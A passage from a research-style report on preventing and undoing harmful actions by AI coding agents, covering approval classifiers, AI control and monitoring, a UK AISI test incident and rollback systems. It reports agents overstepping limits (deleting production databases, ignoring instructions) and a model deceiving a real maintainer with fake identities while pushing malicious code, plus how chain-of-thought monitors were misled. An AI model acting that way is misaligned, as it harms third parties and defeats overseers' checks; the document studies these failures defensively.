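The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. The test included only 52 harmful actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission for the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the shared server. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

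Later results look better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised that share by less than one percentage point. However, the commands in this test were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 overeager actions looked like ordinary problem-solving. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing, which weakens this comparison.

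A classifier can judge consent if it has the relevant evidence. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight model reviewers pairs of cases that differed only in authorization. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after somebody revokes it. Two reviewers were right in all 160 cases. The other six made mistakes, and most of them both allowed forbidden operations and rejected permitted ones. One of the six, built to screen content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

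A high rate of blocked actions can also be misleading. In one set-up, a reviewer stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but for 58 of them it failed to give a usable answer, which the system treated as a refusal. Adding reviewers can also block valid work. On a separate set of 1,215 requests, a second reviewer placed after a good first one removed one wrong approval but vetoed 171 valid requests.

The approving model also lacks evidence of what a command will do, as we would expect from the projection argument in the previous section. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command and differed only in the code that the command started. Their system, Caper, runs the command in a container with no network access, gives the approving model a short report of the changes, and discards them if the model refuses.

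| Information the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it left the approving model so unsure that it blocked most of the harmless twins. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with Claude Code's auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier in this test, so the figure may not apply to the product that Anthropic ships. Caper would show an action at an outside service only as an attempted connection, so it could not have shown Crane the contents of the volume at Railway.

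### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions during a long project, and one of them deletes the only copy of some valuable data. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the agent's actions would be irreversible, including the deletion.

The chance of stopping the deletion is

*s* × *d*

where *s* is the chance that the harness submits the action to the decider and *d* is the chance that the decider then refuses it. When the harness submits everything, *s* is 1. When it submits only irreversible actions, suppose it recognises the deletion as one of them nine times out of ten. The remaining assumptions borrow from the studies above:

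- A reviewer worn down by prompts refuses 5% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones.
- A fresh but inattentive reviewer refuses 17% and 3%.
- A reviewer who knows the task refuses 60% and 6%.
- A classifier refuses 83% and 0.4%.

| Arrangement | Questions for a person | Harmless actions refused | Chance of stopping the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-down reviewer, all actions | 2,000 | About 60 | 5% |
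| Inattentive reviewer, irreversible actions only | 16 | Fewer than 1 | 15% |
| Reviewer who knows the task, irreversible actions only | 16 | About 1 | 54% |
| Classifier alone, all actions | 0 | About 8 | 83% |
| Classifier, then a reviewer who knows the task | About 9 | Fewer than 1 | 50% |

A reviewer would need more than five and a half hours to answer 2,000 questions at ten seconds each, but only 16 minutes to answer 16 questions at a minute each. Asking only about irreversible actions therefore takes much less time, and under these assumptions it is also safer than asking about everything. It is safer even with the inattentive reviewer, as long as the harness recognises the deletion at least 30% of the time.

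In the last row, a person checks the classifier's alarms, only about one in eleven of which is real. The check lets most of the eight harmless actions proceed, but it also lowers the chance of stopping the deletion from 83% to 50%. A person who can overrule the classifier will sometimes do so when it is right, as Yan's participants did when the model referred actions to them. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how bad the deletion would be. The table is not a good basis for choosing between people and classifiers in general, since the rates come from different tests with different actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

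The weakest assumption is probably that the harness recognises irreversible actions. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the harmful step was running an app's tests, which few people would list as irreversible. At Railway, whether a deletion could be undone depended on how the request arrived.

### Why an instruction is not an approval step

The harness adds an instruction such as "Do not touch production" to the model's context, and the same model that proposes the actions has to apply it. If the model proposes a forbidden action anyway, nothing blocks the call. Yue's order to wait described an approval step, but it was only text, which compaction could drop.

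In addition to the reports in which the instruction had disappeared, Zhong and colleagues found 38 in which the model still had an explicit instruction and ignored it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with an enforced gate on four coding agents. With a neutral instruction file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Where there was a gate, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and it refused one agent seven times in a single task. These numbers are too small to show how much safer the gate is, and the paper gives no verdict. They do suggest that agents mostly stay within bounds without a gate, which may be why written rules seem to work until an agent breaks one.

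Instructions are still worth writing, partly because a classifier that receives the user's messages can use them as evidence of what the user wants.

### Approval for one action on one object

When a person approves an action, the harness has to determine what the approval covers. Choosing "Don't ask again" turns one decision into permission for actions that nobody has considered yet. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach.

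A narrow approval specifies the action, the object and how long the approval lasts. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` shows why the object and the period matter. If the approval had been tied to specific objects, it would have had to list the course platform's database, and he would surely have noticed it there. If he had approved the command while it was still fairly safe, an approval without an expiry would have covered a far more destructive action later.

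*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses narrow approvals so that someone else can verify consent afterwards. In this scheme, the company that provides an agent makes specific promises, such as never deleting anything without permission, and deposits money to back them. When the user approves an action, the harness writes a record that names the session, the action, the tool and its exact inputs. An approval to email Alice does not cover a different recipient or a changed message. Because the harness makes the record itself, the agent cannot later claim a permission it never received.

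To make tampering detectable, the software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the log after every entry. For the first *n* entries of the log *T*, the fingerprint is

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(*T*<sub>1:*n*</sub>)

The software signs each fingerprint and sends it to the user. If the provider later alters any of those *n* entries, the log no longer matches the fingerprint. A user who suspects a broken promise can file a claim. An independent verifier then checks the log and looks for a matching approval that came before the action. If there is none, the user receives a payment from the deposit. The user also wins if the provider fails to produce the log within three days.

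On three sets of agent tests, the verifier detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the agent had obtained consent in ordinary conversation, which a program cannot check reliably. When Hua and colleagues changed the harness to explicitly record consent and other relevant facts, detection rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

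The scheme assumes that the provider's harness records everything faithfully, and it compensates the user without restoring the data. Narrow approvals also mean more prompts. If an agent needs separate approval for each of 200 emails, the user is likely to start approving them without reading long before the last one. To limit this, a single approval could cover a fixed list of 200 named messages, and the agent would ask again only if the list changed.

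## What AI control proposals cover

AI control aims to build safeguards that work even if a model is deliberately trying to defeat them. Developers train models to behave as intended, which is called alignment, but they cannot yet guarantee the result. Control proposals therefore assume that the training may have failed and that the model may be working against the people who oversee it. Claude Code's auto mode already withholds the agent's own comments from the classifier that approves actions, so the agent cannot argue for approval. AI control extends this kind of precaution to everything a model does.

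AI control proposals rely mainly on monitoring, restricted access and human audit. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), or both. Restricted access keeps the model away from whatever it could use to do the most damage, and human auditors read the records that the monitor flags. The paper also finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

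Laboratories use control safeguards when they argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model, then considers monitoring and the capabilities the model would need to work against its developer unnoticed, including opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and "careful and decisive action".

The most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes from this that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization, rather than on tests before release. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind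 the models' capabilities. Both papers argue for better control, but neither is mainly about mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

### Why a defence against sabotage might cover accidents

A model that wanted to ruin PocketOS could send Railway the same deletion request that Crane's agent sent. A safeguard that stops the saboteur's request would also stop the careless agent's, because the request and the damage are the same. The careless agent should be easier to stop, since it doesn't disguise what it is doing or wait until nobody is watching.

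The argument is easy to state exactly. Let *Π* be the set of all the ways the model might behave, from honest work to sabotage, and *F* the set of actions that the developer counts as failures. As before, *E* is the set of actions the agent carries out. A successful control argument shows that, for some small probability *ε*,

max<sub>*π* ∈ *Π*</sub> Pr(*E* ∩ *F* ≠ ∅ | *π*) ≤ *ε*

Honest but careless behaviour is one member of *Π*, so its chance of causing a failure is also at most *ε*. If this works in practice, control would cover the most common kind of harm, since nearly all the real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues counted involved no attacker. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives the argument some support by listing both mistakes and unauthorized actions as things that monitoring should detect.

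The logic is sound, but whether it applies to a given company's agent depends on what the company includes in *F*, when its safeguards take effect, and how often the company can use them.

### Damage that nobody counted as a failure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It covers only the failures its writers chose to consider. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. Sabotage is worth testing for, but a model could pass and still delete a research team's only data set while tidying up. In the notation above, the guarantee covers *F*, but the principal cares about *H*, the set of all harmful actions.

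Some evidence in a safety case may not apply to accidents. A developer might argue that a model is too clumsy to carry out a long secret plan, which would be a good reason to worry less about sabotage, but clumsiness makes accidents more likely. Evidence that a model cannot keep secrets is also irrelevant to the case of Grigorev's agent, which announced `terraform destroy` before running it.

A developer can add data loss to the list of failures, which seems easy to justify when an AI system deletes a production database. Deciding where the list should end is much harder. If every unwanted file deletion counts, the safeguards have to handle a very large number of small cases.

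### Review that comes too late

Monitoring after the fact is more useful against sabotage than against accidents. If sabotage takes weeks, the developer has time to notice the early steps and withdraw the model. Crane's agent caused the loss with a single call, so an auditor who read the record an hour later could have explained what happened and perhaps sped up the recovery, but could not have prevented the loss.

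A safety case that relies on later audits may be adequate against sabotage but provide almost no protection against deletions. To cover deletions, it needs a monitor that blocks the action or a system that delays the effect until someone has reviewed it.

### Frequent mistakes that look routine

Auditing takes a lot of work even when auditors know what they are looking for. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To find any others, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the search had flagged. At a minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 working years to read the flagged ones. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity, but the search selected transcripts by signs such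 as public network addresses, so it would have missed an agent that only erased a local folder.

Mistakes also differ from sabotage in what happens after a developer catches one. Suppose a safeguard catches each harmful attempt with probability *c*. If the developer withdraws the model after the first catch, the expected number of attempts that get through before then is

(1 − *c*) / *c*

With *c* = 0.9, that is about 0.11, so a saboteur will probably fail. But a company can't withdraw its agents every time one tries to delete the wrong thing, because it would soon have none left. If the agents make 500 harmful mistakes in a year and the safeguard catches each with probability 0.9, about 50 get through. Fixing the causes the company discovers should lower that number, but the same safeguard still performs far worse against mistakes than against sabotage.

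Deterrence has a similar limit. It might stop a model from attempting sabotage if the model expects the monitor to catch it, but an agent that doesn't know it is making a mistake has no reason to hold back.

### Harm that the principal asked for

AI control proposals treat the model as untrusted and judge its actions by what the people in charge say should happen. If a principal names the wrong database table for deletion, an obedient agent will delete it, and a monitor that compares the agent's actions with its instructions will not flag the deletion. An auditor who works for the same principal may have the same wrong list of tables and so miss the error too.

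Grigorev's case is close to this. If a monitor had stopped `terraform destroy` and referred it to him, he would probably have approved it, as he did for the agent. A reviewer who independently checked the state file could have prevented the loss, but would have been correcting Grigorev as much as the agent.

### The UK AI Security Institute test

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude model Mythos 5 deliberately took harmful actions through access that its testers had given it. UK AISI was testing how well seven models could solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which Anthropic's *An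 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the task instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and the model first tried methods within the rules. UK AISI notes that faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also acted this way in some runs where the intended solution was available.

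No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The test included internet access, and UK AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But it plainly didn't want them to attack strangers, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The attack was therefore authorized only in the sense that the institute's own system allowed the connection. In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them.

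It is harder to establish how far the model understood that it was attacking real people. During the run, it described them as simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to make clear that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually answered that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

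Anthropic's own replays suggest that Mythos 5 may be much easier to dissuade before it starts the attack than afterwards. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic had edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from the middle of the attack onwards, a similar edit made it stop in 5%.

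Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If they are right, the conduct falls somewhere between an accident and sabotage, because the model deceived a stranger on purpose but did so to complete the exercise it had been given. The evidence does not suggest a plot against UK AISI. Control proposals assume that a model may be hostile, which is useful here because a safeguard that works against a hostile model doesn't require anyone to settle what this one believed.

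The safeguards that would have helped were switched off or missing. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic after the fact, and the institute concedes that a monitor built to watch the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic judges the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible because cyber classifiers are built to detect this kind of activity, but for the same reason they would probably not flag a valid request to delete a volume.

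Anthropic tested its monitors on its earlier incidents and found a weakness in offline monitoring that also matters for accidents. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the offline monitors, which read the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the actions harmless.

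An honest mistake can mislead a monitor in the same way. An agent that wrongly believes it is deleting test data will sincerely write innocent-sounding reasoning. Safeguards that detect sabotage from what an agent writes about its plans therefore give little protection against accidents. The argument that safeguards against sabotage also protect against accidents is strongest for those that assess the action and its effects.

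Newer models may behave better, but this is hard to tell. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which could explain some or all of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, though it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

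UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected". UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the test, and redesigned evaluations. A testing institute can restrict internet access if it accepts somewhat less realistic tests, but a company that uses an agent to maintain its database can't remove the agent's access to that database.

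### Which harmful actions control covers

Control fits the UK AISI case well, but its coverage of the deletions varies:

| Harmful action | Does control cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code sent to an unrelated project | Yes | Deliberate attacks are what control is for, provided the safeguards are on |
| PocketOS's volume deleted with a token from another file | By extension | A saboteur could send the same request, but data loss must count as a failure and the monitor must act first |
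| Yue's emails deleted after the agent lost her instruction | By extension, but weakly | Each deletion is small and resembles the assigned work |
| The course platform destroyed with Grigorev's consent | Mostly not | The person a monitor would have asked had already agreed |
| A table deleted because the principal named the wrong one | No | The agent did what its principal asked |

Restricted access is the control measure that carries over most easily, because it works the same way whatever the agent intends. It is the same as least privilege, so it also has difficulty preventing damage when a task requires changing something valuable. Monitoring and audit can cover more of those tasks, but only if a person or model detects the harmful action in time to stop it.

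## Undoing changes inside the agent's environment

A monitor that blocks actions has to detect a harmful one before it takes effect. If the principal can undo the action, someone can also detect the harm afterwards, which is often much easier. For example, the Replit agent's commands looked routine, and the damage was easier to see from the empty tables they left behind.

### What makes an action reversible

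An action is reversible if, from the state it produces, some available sequence of steps restores the earlier state at an acceptable cost.

The idea of a reversible action comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action "uniformly reversible" if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it whatever the state was beforehand. Deleting a file is not uniformly reversible, because the steps to rebuild the file depend on its contents. Saving a snapshot first makes the deletion uniformly reversible, because the same restore command works for every file.

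Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add costs and uncertain outcomes. Let *s* be the state before an action *a*, and *δ*(*s*, *a*) the set of states that the action might produce. The action is reversible from *s* within a budget *k* if

cost(*s*′ → *s*) ≤ *k* for every *s*′ in *δ*(*s*, *a*)

The cost of undoing an action can be measured by the lowest-cost way back or by the worst case, and the two can differ greatly. In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, a shopping agent puts an item in a basket, and taking it out again costs 1 unit. If the item sells out before it reaches the basket, a new search also costs 1, so a budget of 1 guarantees a way back. To undo an order after the item has shipped, the agent has to return it (10 units), search again (1) and put it back in the basket (1), for a total of 12. But the item may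 sell out each time the agent tries to add it, so the worst case has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action if no acceptable budget guarantees a way back.

It also matters who can carry out the steps. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. Crane and Grigorev were lucky to get their data back, and a company should not plan on the same outcome. Neither deletion met the second requirement, because each man depended on a hosting company's staff to find a copy he could not reach.

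### Snapshots, version control and database recovery

Four common mechanisms let people return to an earlier state, and each has gaps:

| Mechanism | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Stores every committed version of selected files | Uncommitted edits, ignored files, anything outside the project |
| File-system snapshots, such as those of ZFS and Btrfs | Keep the old data when a program writes new data | The difference between the agent's changes and everyone else's |
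| Soft deletion | Hides a deleted item and erases it only after a delay | Overwritten contents, and deletions that bypass the delay |
| Point-in-time database recovery | Starts from an old copy and replays the log of changes up to a chosen moment | Legitimate changes after that moment, and all data outside the database |

Zhong and colleagues point out that the files Git ignores are often sensitive or very large. Git's history also sits in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete unless a sandbox protects it. ZFS and Btrfs store data in their own formats, so a user with an ordinary disk has to move everything to a new file system before using them.

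Some agents keep their own undo log. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one in the coding agent OpenDev, which saves a file's contents before each edit. The log covers only edits made through the agent's own file tools, so it does not record deletions made by shell commands. It also discards its oldest entries when full. OpenDev therefore also keeps a second, hidden Git repository, which takes a snapshot at every step that changes files.

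A documented undo command may not fully restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested several on Git and on SQLite, a small database program. One SQLite tool made its changes permanent before responding to the agent, so a later `ROLLBACK` command could not undo them. Undoing a Git commit made partway through a merge restored the files and the branch, but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

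Restoring one system without the others can leave them inconsistent. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database. Their system, Planarian, restores both. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs, and it saves the old rows before each supported database change. To undo the changes, it writes the old rows back to the database in reverse order and then restores the local snapshot. It refuses database requests that it cannot reverse. On 50 database tasks, this added about 3% to the running time.

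Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which is rarely true of a production database. Alternatively, with a branching database such as Neon or Dolt, an agent could convert a company's only bookings table on a branch, a separate version of the database, while customers continue to use the original. Someone would still have to combine the converted table with the bookings made in the meantime.

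### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

A system can keep the agent's changes away from the real data until someone accepts them, rather than repair the data afterwards. Databases have long done this with transactions, which group changes so that all of them take effect or none do. *TxBox* (Jana, Porter and Shmatikov, 2011) applied the idea to whole programs. It ran an untrusted program inside an operating system transaction, inspected the combined effects, and then committed them or rolled them back without undoing other programs' changes.

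The TxBox paper gives the example of a malicious video add-on that may write only to the user's video folder. An ordinary sandbox lets it damage the videos and stops it only when it tries to connect to the network. TxBox would also undo the damage, because the forbidden connection cancels the whole transaction. But if the add-on ruined the videos without breaking a rule, TxBox would commit the ruined files, because it relies on a policy to decide what to commit, and a policy can allow harmful actions just as a sandbox can.

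YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response to their 290 reports, leaves the decision to the user. It works as follows:

1. **The staged view.** The harness runs every command on top of YoloFS, whatever program the command starts. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately and leaves the real file alone. A table records what the agent should find at each changed location: a staged file, a real file from somewhere else, or nothing.
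2. **The journal.** YoloFS adds a line to a journal for each change to this table, including what was at that location before.
3. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS marks the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier mark. The abandoned steps stay in the journal, so the agent can return to them and the user can inspect them.
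4. **Commit.** At the end the user reviews the net changes and commits or discards them. YoloFS refuses a commit that comes from the agent.

YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command, so nobody has to guess which commands are dangerous. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving data only before actions that a system classifies as destructive, and such a system might well have missed the test run that erased the records in the Replit reconstruction. However, nothing can undo an agent's reading a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user has not approved.

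Suppose a folder contains `draft.txt` and `final.txt`, and the user asks the agent to keep only the latest version. The agent wrongly assumes the draft is newer, so it deletes `final.txt` and then renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt`.

| Command | What the journal records | What the agent finds | What is on the real disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | Both files | Both files |
| Delete `final.txt` | `final.txt` was the real file and is now absent | `draft.txt` | Both files |
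| Rename `draft.txt` to `final.txt` | `final.txt` now points to the real draft, and `draft.txt` is absent | `final.txt`, with the draft's text | Both files |

If the agent goes back to the snapshot between the two commands, YoloFS rebuilds the table from the first journal line alone, and the agent finds only `draft.txt`. If the user discards everything, the real files stay unchanged, but if the user commits, YoloFS moves the draft into place and the newer text is lost. An inattentive user might well commit, because the folder now holds a single file called `final.txt`, which is roughly what the user requested.

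### Damage that the agent took for part of its goal

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a program for checking code style also deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, some hid the damage behind several layers of other scripts, and some were compiled programs whose code the agent could not easily read. Nobody told the agent to look for damage.

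Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it on its own in 8 of the 11. When the style checker deleted two files, the agent said this seemed "unusual for a linting tool" and restored them.

In the other three tasks the agent received the same kind of list and accepted the damage:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
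- An installation script replaced the project's settings, including a file that usually holds passwords and keys, with production defaults. The agent judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
- A program for repairing settings files reset them. The agent read the results and took them for the repairs it had been asked to make.

In all three cases, YoloFS gave the agent an accurate list of the changes, but the list could not show whether the user wanted them. There is no reason for a style checker to delete files, but there is often a good reason for an installer to change settings. The agent supplied a plausible reason for the changes itself.

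This probably makes 8 out of 11 too high an estimate of how often agents would undo their own overeager actions. In these tests, someone else's script did the damage, so the list of changes included something the agent didn't expect. When an agent deletes `old_results/` because it thinks the folder is rubbish, a report that the folder is gone only confirms that the command worked. The sample is also very small. Even if the eleven tasks were a fair sample of hidden damage, the true rate of self-correction could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

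Zhong and colleagues count the three remaining cases as still correctable by the user, since the real files were intact. That is much better than discovering the damage after it has happened to the real files, but preventing it now depends on the user's review. The tests did not measure whether users would notice the damage. They would probably notice a missing source folder, but might not notice a changed settings file after an installation.

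This kind of review may work better than approval prompts because the user sees the actual effects instead of a command, and reviews them once at the end, when the agent isn't waiting. In the tests of Caper, a model that received a report of observed effects also blocked far fewer harmless tasks. But a long session may change thousands of files, and a user who has to accept all the changes before using the result has a strong incentive to skim.

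Staging did not hinder routine work. On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. It interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without. Codex also averaged 0.4, so that rate is not unusually low. The count includes only the times when the agent could not continue without the user. It leaves out the final review, to which YoloFS moves much of the user's work.

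### Restoring the agent's context as well

After a rollback, the agent's context may still describe changes that no longer exist. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a harness can always cut the context, which is only text, back to an earlier point, but can restore the outside world only in part.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves the agent's context and the state of its workspace, the folder in which it works, each time the harness calls the model. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the context together from that point and adds the note to the context.

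One example involves Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent had to repair the library and catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately broken ones that had to stay unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which caused the program to overwrite the six files with repaired versions.

An agent that could not rewind later made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. Another agent started from scratch after each failure, with notes from earlier attempts. Each restart restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and the agent had still not succeeded after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, and used the right setting.

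Zhuang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks in several configurations:

| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restart from scratch, with notes | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but not its files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent then worked from a description that no longer matched the files on disk. Without the note, the agent presumably often repeated its mistake.

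In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks when a small second model reviewed every action and blocked those it considered unsafe. A better reviewer would surely interfere less with the agent's work, but the result shows one advantage of undo: the agent can try something risky and go back if it fails.

The gain has limits. Agents with AgentRewind recovered 30% of 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, compared with 8% for agents that just carried on. In the benchmark, agents also received a message after each submission identifying the first requirement they had failed. In ordinary use, an agent gets no such message when it deletes the only copy of something, and in most of the real cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent carried on regardless. AgentRewind is therefore good evidence that rollback helps agents finish difficult work, but weaker evidence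 that agents will use it to repair harm they haven't noticed.

AgentRewind also doesn't restore the history of a Git repository at the top level of the workspace, so if the agent rewrites that history, it stays rewritten.

### Conditions for undo to work

The record of the earlier state must be kept where the agent has no permission to alter or delete it. Grigorev's nightly snapshots disappeared along with his database, as did the backups that PocketOS kept in the volume its agent deleted. AgentRewind keeps its snapshots outside the workspace, but that alone would not stop an agent with wider disk access from deleting them.

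Someone must also notice the damage before the record expires. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, users noticed only later in 10%. A 48-hour delay on deletions is long enough when a website goes down, but it helps little with a table that the company consults once a quarter. By the time somebody opens that table, the most recent snapshots may contain the damage too. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot can still hold bad content, so the latest one is not always the right one to restore.

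Finally, the rollback must not erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by trying to undo an agent's edit to a file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the saved file erased the later work every time. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, and undoes only the agent's changes. This preserved the later work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

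The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's step also deleted that row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

The last two conditions conflict. Suppose a rental platform takes 20 bookings an hour and its staff discover after six hours that an agent has corrupted the prices. Restoring the whole database to its state before the damage would lose 120 bookings. If they discover it after a week, the loss would be 3,360. A longer record makes a late recovery possible, but by then the company may need to repair only the prices.

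### Putting a value on undo

How much undo is worth depends on how often it would work and what failure would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a session causes serious harm, *r* the chance that the principal can then recover, *c* the cost of recovering, and *L* the full loss if recovery fails. The expected loss per session is

*E* = *p* × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L*]

The cost *c* should include the outage, the staff's time and any legitimate work that the rollback erases. The chance of recovery can be broken down into three parts:

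*r* = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × *r*<sub>3</sub>

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the record survives the agent's actions, *r*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that someone then notices the damage before the record expires, and *r*<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the restoration then works.

Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful, recovery costs $2,000, and a full loss costs $500,000. These numbers and the chances in the table are invented.

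| Arrangement | *r*<sub>1</sub> | *r*<sub>2</sub> | *r*<sub>3</sub> | *r* | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | – | – | – | 0 | $500 |
| Record that the agent can delete | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.44 | $280 |
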